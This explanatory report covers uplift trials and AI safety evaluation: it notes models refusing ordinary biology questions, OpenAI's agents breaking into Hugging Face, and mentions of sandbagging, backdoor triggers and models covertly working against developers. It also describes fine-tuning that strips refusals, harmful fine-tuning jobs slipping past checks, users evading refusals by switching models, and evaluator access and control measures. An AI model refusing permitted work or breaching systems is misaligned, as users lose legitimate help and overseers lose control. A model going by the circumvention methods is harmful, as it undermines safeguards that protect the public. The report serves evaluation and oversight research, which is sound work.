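Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a novice has a 20% chance without models, this means about 28% with them, and plausibly 15% to 52%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and five tasks are few from which to generalize to a typical one. Still, the estimate makes a tenfold uplift look very unlikely for these users and models.

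### The model alone and the person using it

Newsmax reports that when Bean and colleagues gave the medical scenarios directly to the models, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. The models alone therefore outperformed the people using them by at least 60 percentage points on identifying conditions, but by only about 12 points on choosing an action, which the models often got wrong even on their own.

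*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that scores on "preformulated" cases don't show that a model can conduct a consultation, because somebody has already collected the patient's details. This is a good objection to using the 94.9% to predict results for real patients, but it matters less for the comparison within the trial, because the participants also had a detailed written scenario and could have typed all of it in.

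In the computer-based biology study, the best model alone usually outscored the novices, although the novices had several models and much more time. It scored 49.2% on a molecular biology test, compared with the novices' 25.3%, and 60.5% on a set of practical research questions, compared with 42.2%. The researchers had just asked the models each question, without worked examples. A participant who copied the best model's answer to every question would probably have beaten most of the others.

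That participant would have needed to know which model was best. The novices sometimes matched the average model, as on a test about human pathogens, where both scored about 41%. They beat even the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, by 27.8% to 21.1%. But the study used only 18 of those questions, so 27.8% corresponds to five right answers. A few participants had also found exam questions online.

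### What people leave out of their questions

A person gets a good result only if they tell the model what it needs to know, the model answers correctly, and they recognise and follow the right answer. In a hypothetical case where each step succeeds or fails independently, the overall chance of success is the three chances multiplied together.

| Situation | User gives enough detail | Model then answers correctly | User follows the right answer | Overall |
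|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 95% | 65% | 37% |
| Model never makes a mistake | 60% | 100% | 65% | 39% |
| Model asks for missing details | 90% | 95% | 65% | 56% |
| User always recognises the right answer | 60% | 95% | 100% | 57% |

Making the model more knowledgeable would hardly help this user, because the model was already good at the part of the task it controls. But it would raise the model's score from 95% to 100% in a test of the model alone.

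In the medical trial, missing details were a large part of the problem. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a New York Times report, says that about half of the mistakes appeared to be the user's. One person mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but not where they were or how often they came, and the model suggested indigestion. Those details would probably have pointed it to gallstones. According to Newsmax, the team studied only about 30 conversations closely, so the estimate of half is rough if it comes from those.

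The model's advice also depended on word choices that a user has no way to know are important. Two people described the same symptoms of bleeding on the brain. The one who called it the "worst headache ever" got advice to go to hospital, while the one who called it a "terrible" headache got advice to lie down in a dark room.

A doctor would have asked about the pain, and *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) suggests why a model may not. A model's early training teaches it to continue the text it is given but doesn't teach it to notice what is missing. Bean told the New York Times that knowing what to ask may be partly the model's responsibility. If so, the product is partly at fault when users struggle to get the right advice, and a developer could reduce that difficulty without teaching the model more medicine.

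Novices in the laboratory had a similar problem. Hong and colleagues point out that a beginner may not know which follow-up question to ask. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Much of the work involved judging things by eye, but 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a picture.

### Choosing among answers

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that the models often gave a mix of good and bad information, which users struggled to tell apart. Some users also misunderstood or ignored the advice. A grader who tests a model without users may credit a right answer that appears among several wrong ones, but a patient has to pick one and act on it.

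Zhang and colleagues estimate from participants' written notes that 83.1% of those in the computer-based biology study tried to verify the models' output, and that about half were unsure which model to believe. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. That makes sense on tests where the model outperforms the user, since a novice who overrules it will usually be wrong. But on a problem that the model gets wrong, the same deference would lead the novice to a wrong answer. When participants who had models said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time.

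One laboratory task required participants to choose the right DNA fragments and chemicals from a long list, and the models frequently got these wrong. Participants with access to models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

### Hands-on skill

The two biology studies used models of the same generation and participants with little relevant experience, yet the study of computer-based tasks found a large uplift and the study of laboratory tasks found at most a modest one. The most likely reason is that a computer-based task only requires the right answer, while a laboratory task also has to be carried out by hand. Keeping cells alive, for example, takes clean technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of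 any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn such skills better from demonstrations than from text.

The change in participants' opinions between the second week and the eighth fits this explanation. People without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that theirs had.

It is harder to say how much participants would have gained from better prompting. Those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between the amount of use and success. But struggling participants may have asked more questions, which could hide a real benefit. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning some participants to receive much more training in using models than the four hours everyone received here.

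### Whether safeguards got in the way

These results provide little evidence about how well safeguards work. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety classifiers switched off, so their participants' difficulties had other causes. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards in place. They report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting sensitive information, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use.

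The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the 89.6% figure suggests. A language model read the participants' notes and looked for complaints about refusals or filters, and 89.6% is the share for whom it found none. Nobody asked the participants whether safeguards had hindered them, so someone who met a refusal, switched to another model and didn't mention it would count as having had no difficulty. The denominator is also unclear, because 89.6% matches 69 out of 77 but no whole number out of the study's 57 participants.

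Many of the questions were ordinary biology that there is no reason to block. On the long virology task, two of the four models tested alone refused most or all of the prompts. A participant with a choice of models could get around a refusal by asking another model, which a developer would miss if it tested only its own model's refusals.

### How the results age

The participants in the medical trial used the models about a year before the results came out. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had since retired the version tested, and that its current models are much better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. These are the company's own figures, and if the original rate was low, the new one may still be low. *CARE-Bench* (August 2026), a test of how models advise patients, found that 11 models, including GPT-5.5, recognised on average only about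 a third of the cases in which they needed more information, even with prompting, though the best of them may do better. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* also cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a newer product made for health questions, which advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies tested. The gap between what models can do and what users obtain from them may well have narrowed since the trial, but it has probably not closed.

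The computer-based results are likely to become outdated soonest. Users can now give an agent a whole problem instead of dividing it into questions and putting the answers together themselves. As agents do more of the eliciting, users' scores should move towards the score of the model alone. On the molecular biology test, matching the model's score would have raised the novices' result from 25.3% to 49.2%, with no improvement in the model's knowledge. For work done entirely on a computer, an agent's own score is therefore probably a better forecast of what users will get next year than a trial conducted with users last year.

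In the laboratory, newer models should make fewer of the mistakes that misled people choosing DNA fragments. Hong and colleagues note that Biomni Lab, a specialised biology system, already makes fewer errors in sequence analysis. They also expect people to get better at using models with experience. An agent still can't do the physical work for a novice, so the practical part of the gap should last longer, though video guidance or automated equipment could reduce it.

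Both biology studies had to stop the control group from seeing the AI-written summaries that search engines now show by default. Soon, hardly anyone may use the internet without AI, so trials may have to compare a new model with an older one to measure anything useful.

### Determined and expert users

We can learn little about rare cases from averages over a hundred or so volunteers. Suppose one novice in 1,000 could get dramatic help from a model. A group of 77 would have only about a 7% chance of including such a person, and one success would barely change the average anyway. This doesn't matter for most products, but it does when a single success could cause a catastrophe.

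The volunteers also worked under limits that a determined person would not accept. Hong and colleagues' participants could not study the tasks at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks. Most of the people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions were hourly staff with no bonus for good results. On the other hand, participants in the laboratory trial had a fully equipped workplace and did not have to obtain any materials, which would be a serious obstacle for a real novice. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

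Neither biology study gave models to experts. The computer-based study included experts only as a baseline for the novices' scores. Experts might get much more from a model than beginners do, because they can ask precise questions and reject bad answers. But they also know more to begin with, so the model has less to add. In the laboratory trial, prior experience with biology made no clear difference to how much the models helped, but all the participants were close to beginners.

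All the participants used finished models through an ordinary interface, and none of them could fine-tune one.

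## When users can fine-tune the model themselves

Some users can fine-tune a model as well as prompt it, either by paying the developer to run the training or by downloading an open-weight model and training it themselves. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses, so a developer's prompt-only tests can underestimate what these users can get the model to do.

### Fine-tuning as a paid service

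Suppose the owner of the homework website wants a model that passes the chemistry exam without the worksheet table. OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes uploading a file of example prompts with the responses the customer wants, so the owner could upload 200 solved questions. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the alternative, reinforcement learning, for which the customer supplies prompts and a grader, such as the program that counts atoms.

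The fine-tuned model stays on the developer's servers, and the customer sends it questions through the API as before, without getting its weights. The developer can therefore still filter the model's answers, monitor the traffic and withdraw the model.

Developers also screen fine-tuning jobs. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models, described two checks in its 2025 documentation. First, a program scans the training data, and the job fails if any content exceeds a set severity level in categories such as violence or self-harm. After training, Microsoft tests the new model for harmful responses before the customer can use it. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) note in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* that researchers have also proposed changing the training itself, for example by mixing in examples of safe behaviour.

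These checks can stop honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected training files as unsafe although nothing in them broke its rules. In another, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer says the same dataset and settings that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one. A reply says OpenAI has released an update to prevent this.

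The checks exist because fine-tuning can undo safety training. In 2023, researchers found that a small amount of training data could weaken the safeguards of a model on OpenAI's service, according to the research institute Stanford HAI.

### Which closed models customers can still train

By late 2026, OpenAI had nearly closed its fine-tuning service. In May, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

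The models on offer are also old. In June 2026, OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning listed only GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, mini and nano. OpenAI scheduled nano for shutdown in October 2026 and the other two for 14 January 2027, and fine-tuned versions are shut down with their base models. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will normally be able to use the result for about a week. Reinforcement fine-tuning worked only on o4-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

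Microsoft extended support for fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for its current customers in February, according to a post on its blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). Google lets customers fine-tune some of its closed Gemini models, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* gives the steps. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), a summary of Google's documentation, lists Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5. If that secondhand list is right, Google's customers can fine-tune much newer models than OpenAI's can.

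For OpenAI's newest models, a good test with prompts and tools should therefore still show what ordinary customers can get the models to do, as long as nobody steals the weights. For the Gemini models on the list, the developer also needs to know what the model can do after a customer has fine-tuned it.

### Detecting harmful fine-tuning

Scanning training examples one at a time misses some harmful fine-tuning jobs. Egler and colleagues collected eight kinds of harmful fine-tuning from earlier research and used OpenAI's service to train a model with each. All eight got past the existing checks. The researchers also trained five models for harmless purposes, such as answering in Kashmiri, a language with little training text.

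An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 then audited all 13 models. It could read the training data, request a summary of the whole file, question both the original model and the fine-tuned one, write code, and run a standard set of 330 harmful requests, which it could adapt to what it found in the data. It ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools, or 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per set.

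When a score of 9 or more counted as an alarm, the agent with all its tools detected 56.2% of harmful fine-tuning (90 of 160 audits), with a false-alarm rate of 1% (one in 100 audits). One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely. It could be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%, and the 100 audits covered only five models. When the researchers raised the threshold enough to remove that false alarm, the detection rate fell to 6.2%.

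Access to the training data mattered. An agent that could only question the models detected 1.4% of harmful fine-tuning at the same false-alarm rate, and one that could only read the data detected 23.1%. Many of the harmful models seemed fairly safe when they answered standard questions, so the auditor had to learn from the data what to test. Repeating the audit also helped. A lead agent that reviewed ten audits before giving its own score detected 49.4% with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same ability to read the data and question the models.

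A false-alarm rate of 1% can still create a lot of work for reviewers. Suppose a developer receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 10 of them are harmful. The agent would flag about 6 of the harmful jobs and 100 of the harmless ones. Reviewers would examine about 106 jobs, and about 4 harmful ones would still get through. Some of the false alarms would be partly right, because harmless training can weaken safeguards by accident. The model trained on Kashmiri, for example, sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very usefully.

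Egler and colleagues accept that attackers could still frequently evade their detection agent. But the agent runs before anyone uses the fine-tuned model, and a developer that hosts the model can add filters and monitoring afterwards. The share of harmful fine-tuning jobs that the agent misses is therefore higher than the share of attackers who would get what they wanted.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

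A developer that publishes a model's weights loses all these checks. Users can train their copy on their own computers or on rented ones, since cloud companies also host open models (Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* uses Llama 3.1 as its example). Developers have often estimated the risk of an open-weight release by measuring how often the model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests the released version, while a determined attacker would modify the model first.

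Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it further with reinforcement learning on specialist questions. They also made extra training material on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols (the written steps of an experiment), because this was where the model was furthest behind human experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which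 the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" danger level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

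The table combines the biology results with the expert scores in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers a slightly later version of the model.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions about making biological threats | Above the experts' score of about 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
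| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | Above 63% (the 80th percentile of experts), below 80% (their consensus answers) | One point better in the study, worse in the model card | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in published protocols | Below the median expert's 42% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Mistakes in unpublished protocols | Below 36.4% (the 80th percentile of experts) | Worse | Clearly better |

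The first row shows how misleading a prompt-only test can be for an open-weight model. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on those questions because it refused to answer them, but after fine-tuning it outscored the experts. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

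Training made much less difference in cybersecurity. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, possibly by chance, and the model card puts it 3 percentage points below o3's. No model carried out a whole attack unaided in any of the five simulated networks.

Wallace and colleagues explain why the two subjects differed. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. But gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It failed mostly because of general faults, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent, so a little more training on hacking puzzles did not remove those faults.

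OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either subject. OpenAI also argued that the release would add little to the biological risk from existing open models. These results contributed to its decision to release the model.

The second argument depends on an uneven comparison. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models, which probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them. That strengthens the case that this release added little, but it leaves unknown how dangerous the other models could become with the same training. The argument also weakens each time a developer uses it. If every new open model scores 3 points higher than the last, each release looks harmless by comparison, but ten releases add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend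 that developers also consider absolute risk.

### METR's review

OpenAI had an interest in finding its model safe to release, so outside scrutiny of the method was valuable. It asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review an early draft of the study, details of the training data and results from a trial of the method on o4-mini. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11.

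In October, METR (2025) published an account of its part. It had made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It considers five of those six implemented and the other partly addressed. Several recommendations concerned the test on published protocols. METR reports that an early version of this test had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI corrected the test and reran all the models. It also added the training material on protocol mistakes and reported results for a version of gpt-oss trained only to stop refusing, which helps readers distinguish refusal from inability.

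OpenAI's o3, which METR describes as close to the High threshold, had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests. The protocol test was the fourth, so the verdict on gpt-oss depended heavily on one skill. METR asked OpenAI what scores would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore can't check how OpenAI got from the scores to its verdict, though they can check how it trained and tested the model.

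In this review, OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published account. METR made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to a confidential draft, and says its conclusions did not change.

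### Whether the developer's result limits what others can achieve

A capability ceiling applies only to a stated amount of elicitation, and OpenAI did a lot. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $4 million, so an attacker with the budget OpenAI assumed might be able to spend as much on extra training as OpenAI spent on the original run. But few attackers would also have OpenAI's training software and experience, so it seems unlikely that many outsiders could have elicited much more capability than OpenAI did in the first months after the release.

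Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways to raise the cybersecurity score, including training on a stronger model's successful solutions and having the model choose among several actions at each step. None added more than 4 percentage points. But the researchers estimated that with 367 tries at each professional challenge, the model would solve 75% of them at least once. They think a well-funded group could make that many attempts when searching public code for weaknesses, but that an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

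There are also strong reasons to expect outsiders to do better eventually. Wallace and colleagues describe their scaffolding as simple and their training data as fairly small and incomplete, with no examples of newly discovered weaknesses in real software. OpenAI had removed hazardous biology from the model's original training text, and an outsider could try to put it back. The researchers list this as a possible source of improvement, but it might not bring quick gains, since they found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, which had seen twice as much biology text. METR notes that the study left out better-funded groups, such as a biology company that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights.

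Outsiders also have more time. OpenAI tested the model once, with 2025 methods, but the weights will remain available while training methods, data and scaffolding improve. OpenAI warns in the model card that its cybersecurity results are probably "lower bounds".

The size of the safety margin therefore matters. It was much thinner in biology than in cybersecurity, where even o3 was well below High. In biology, o3 was already close to the threshold, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. A moderate improvement by outsiders might be enough to cross that threshold, but without knowing the thresholds, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how large the improvement would have to be.

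Testing each model separately can also miss part of the risk. Research from January 2026 found that users can combine a closed model's harmless-looking outputs with an open model they train themselves.

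## What access outside evaluators receive

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, but an outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to fine-tune a closed one. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide the access a developer can grant into three levels: black-box, grey-box and white-box. They reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators often got only black-box access, which does not include fine-tuning. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside the companies, but public accounts of those arrangements are much clearer about evaluators' access to documents and staff than about their access to training.

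### Black box, grey box and white box

With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. The evaluator may also get things that customers don't, such as checkpoints from earlier in training, a helpful-only version, the raw written reasoning, or a switch that turns off the filters. This extra access rules out some causes of failure other than inability, but the evaluator still can't train the model. A high score therefore shows that the model has the ability being tested, but a low score doesn't rule it out.

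Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data. The evaluator may also see log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. If the model gives the right equation a probability of 3%, a grey-box evaluator can calculate that figure directly, whereas a black-box evaluator would need about 100 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the equation at least once.

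White-box access lets the evaluator see and change the model's activations (its internal activity as it processes a text), and see the gradients, which show how training would change each weight. The evaluator can also inspect the filters separately from the model. When fine-tuning, a white-box evaluator can write the loss function as well as choose the training examples, whereas a grey-box evaluator has to use the loss function built into the developer's software. A white-box evaluator might add a penalty for large changes to the weights, for example, so that a rise in the score would be more likely to come from an ability the model already had.

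Charnock and colleagues define three overall access levels by combining these kinds of model access with information about the model and time to test it.

| Access level | Main things the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can conclude | When the level might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box access, including a helpful-only version and the raw reasoning, with basic facts about the training data | Whether there are obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
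| 2 | Fine-tuning on any data, log-probabilities, control over sampling, and a description of the developer's own tests | A more reliable estimate of the capability ceiling, and how well safeguards survive a harder test | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| 3 | Activations, gradients, custom loss functions and the filters themselves, with full internal test reports | Probably the most accurate estimate, and whether the developer's reported results hold up | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

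The second level specifies *unfiltered* fine-tuning. The paid services described earlier scan customers' training data and reject files that look harmful, so an evaluator testing what a model could do after training on dangerous biology might have the job rejected, just as an attacker would.

Moving from black-box to grey-box access probably improves estimates of the capability ceiling more than moving from grey-box to white-box. Most of the experiments that recovered hidden abilities used fine-tuning on worked examples, which needs only grey-box access. In the auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, the blue team learned more about Cedar by training it on a single worked solution than from all their earlier work with prompts and the model's internal activity. White-box access may give the most accurate results, as Charnock and colleagues claim, but the evidence comes from open-weight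 models. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

### The case for deeper access

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the main case for giving evaluators more than black-box access in their 2024 paper *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. As Charnock and colleagues summarise it, black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, like the two-space indentation that unlocked Oak in the auditing game. Sampling results also depend heavily on which prompts the evaluator chooses, and fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper estimate of what a model can do.

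Casper also co-wrote the paper on access levels and the unlearning study by Che and colleagues, so the three works are not independent opinions. But the unlearning study did measure how much prompting can underestimate a model's abilities.

Deeper access can also keep evaluators from overestimating a model. With more time and information, they can rerun a test with a suspicious result and find, for instance, that a grading error had inflated it. Readers can have more confidence in the results if evaluators keep access to a model version after the developer replaces it, because somebody else can then repeat the test and the developer can't publish only its best runs.

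The benefit of fine-tuning access will vary with the subject. METR's work on GPT-4 suggested that an evaluator with good tools may lose little by having only an API when the tasks resemble those the developer has already trained the model to do. The case for allowing fine-tuning is strongest in areas such as weapons, where the developer has probably done no such training.

### The developers' concerns

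One concern is that evaluators could leak trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used log-probabilities to infer details of a model's size and design, and other work suggesting that activations and gradients could expose more, perhaps even the weights. Evaluators may also work for several rival companies, and anyone who has seen how one company trains its models will still know it when working for the next.

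The most practical remedy is to train the model on the developer's servers, as paid fine-tuning services do. This clearly works at scale for ordinary jobs, but it is much less tested as a way to let evaluators train the newest models on data that would fail the usual checks.

In hosted training, the developer can see the evaluator's data, so an evaluator who suspects that a developer has tuned its model to fail known tests won't want to hand over new ones. Engineers have proposed secure enclaves, sealed parts of a computer that process data without letting either side read the other's. Another possibility is zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about, say, its training data without showing the data. But Charnock and colleagues note that these tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.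 Secure enclaves, for example, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

To guard against leaks of information, rather than of the model, other industries use accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, supervised reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements. These measures are familiar and fairly cheap, but a non-disclosure agreement can also keep the public from learning what an evaluator found. OpenAI, for example, could have blocked METR from publishing some of its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol.

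An evaluator could also misuse a model with weakened safeguards. Charnock and colleagues imagine a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only version to carry out a cyberattack. Hosted access reduces this risk because the developer can monitor evaluators and cut them off, but it does less to prevent accidents. OpenAI has reported incidents during outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. In one, UK AISI had intentionally given the agents internet access and had the cyber filters disabled, to measure underlying capability under realistic conditions. In another, the testing company Irregular meant to isolate the agents from the internet, but a configuration mistake connected them to it. Both problems can occur without fine-tuning, but an evaluator who has trained a model to stop refusing and to hack better would have even more reason to check that the test environment is closed.

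The last concern is staff time. Someone at the company has to set up the accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, often in the busy weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that common standards would shorten the negotiations, and that a company could appoint one person to deal with evaluators, as happens in other industries. Both ideas are sensible, but neither adds engineers who can safely run unusual training jobs. They conclude that the second access level is "clearly within reach" today. They argue largely by analogy with other industries, but hosted fine-tuning already exists, so the claim seems plausible.

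A developer that will not let outsiders train its model can do the training itself and let them check the method. METR reviewed the worst-case tests on gpt-oss this way. According to METR, the Frontier Model Forum calls this arrangement a "methodology review". It is much less burdensome for the developer than shared access, but the reviewers can only recommend experiments, which the developer may not run.

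### What the rules ask for

Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". They match their three access levels to these standards, with black-box access as the minimum and fine-tuning as part of the state of the art.

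Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that their reading of the Code involves a good deal of interpretation. They base the first level's access to helpful-only models and raw reasoning on a provision about monitoring after release, and argue that evaluators should have the same access before release. They base fine-tuning access on a duty to test safeguards under adversarial pressure. The Code also addresses elicitation directly in an appendix, which they read as allowing extra access, including custom loss functions, to reduce the risk of under-elicitation and undetected sandbagging. A developer that refused to let evaluators fine-tune could reply that the Code calls for good elicitation but doesn't require outsiders to do it.

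Their evidence that fine-tuning is already the state of the art is also weaker than it looks. They cite OpenAI's provision of supervised fine-tuning on custom data as precedent. But elsewhere in the paper they describe this as a form of access available to the public, and OpenAI has since nearly closed the service.

The Code is more definite about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025, and METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests and try some prompts, but will rarely have time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. Fine-tuning takes even longer, and even the blue team in the auditing game ran out of time for some of it.

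Besides causing delay, a longer test gives the developer more time to continue training. If it does so during those four weeks, the model it releases will differ from the one the evaluators tested, as happened with GPT-4 and o1. Access to log-probabilities can partly make up for a short test, because the evaluator gets the same precision from fewer samples.

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The Forum also recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model whenever its users can. This rule works well for testing a model as it is sold. Evaluators could fine-tune the Gemini models that Google lets its customers fine-tune, but not necessarily OpenAI's newest models. The rule does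 not cover theft of a closed model's weights, so an evaluator concerned about theft needs fine-tuning access even when no customer has it.

The Code and AEF-1 mostly concern evaluations that a developer arranges. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can conduct its own evaluations of general-purpose models, to check whether the developer complies with the Act or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access to the model through an API or other appropriate technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The article does not mention fine-tuning, so the Commission would have to argue that fine-tuning access counts as an appropriate technical means.

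### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated the attack. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, and further visits brought the total to six. They had too much material to read in that time, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

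The incident strengthened the case for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, also points out that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before release, and that the risk depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. Models can also notice that they are being tested. Fine-tuning the final model would not reveal what an earlier version did inside the company, so an evaluator may need embedded access as well as fine-tuning access.

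Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such access in September. Anthropic soon announced a partnership with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see.

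On 15 October, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. A Reuters report carried by NDTV describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- Evaluators in the first tier make narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
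- The second tier brings more information and the right to publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may publicly challenge.
- The third tier has similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR's six staff are in this tier, with company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

METR may not access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The Reuters report does not state whether METR may fine-tune Claude, and access to internal systems does not necessarily include permission to run training jobs on them. Still, it would be a little surprising if METR could not fine-tune the model, since Anthropic has fine-tuned models for its own capability tests, and training on the company's servers need not reveal the architecture. SecureBio's current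 task is to review a document, which does not in itself require access to the model.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The AI newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's description of each project.

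| Evaluator | Task | Access to the models |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from relevant checkpoints of that run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected public and unreleased models |
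| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Analysis of the models' internal workings |

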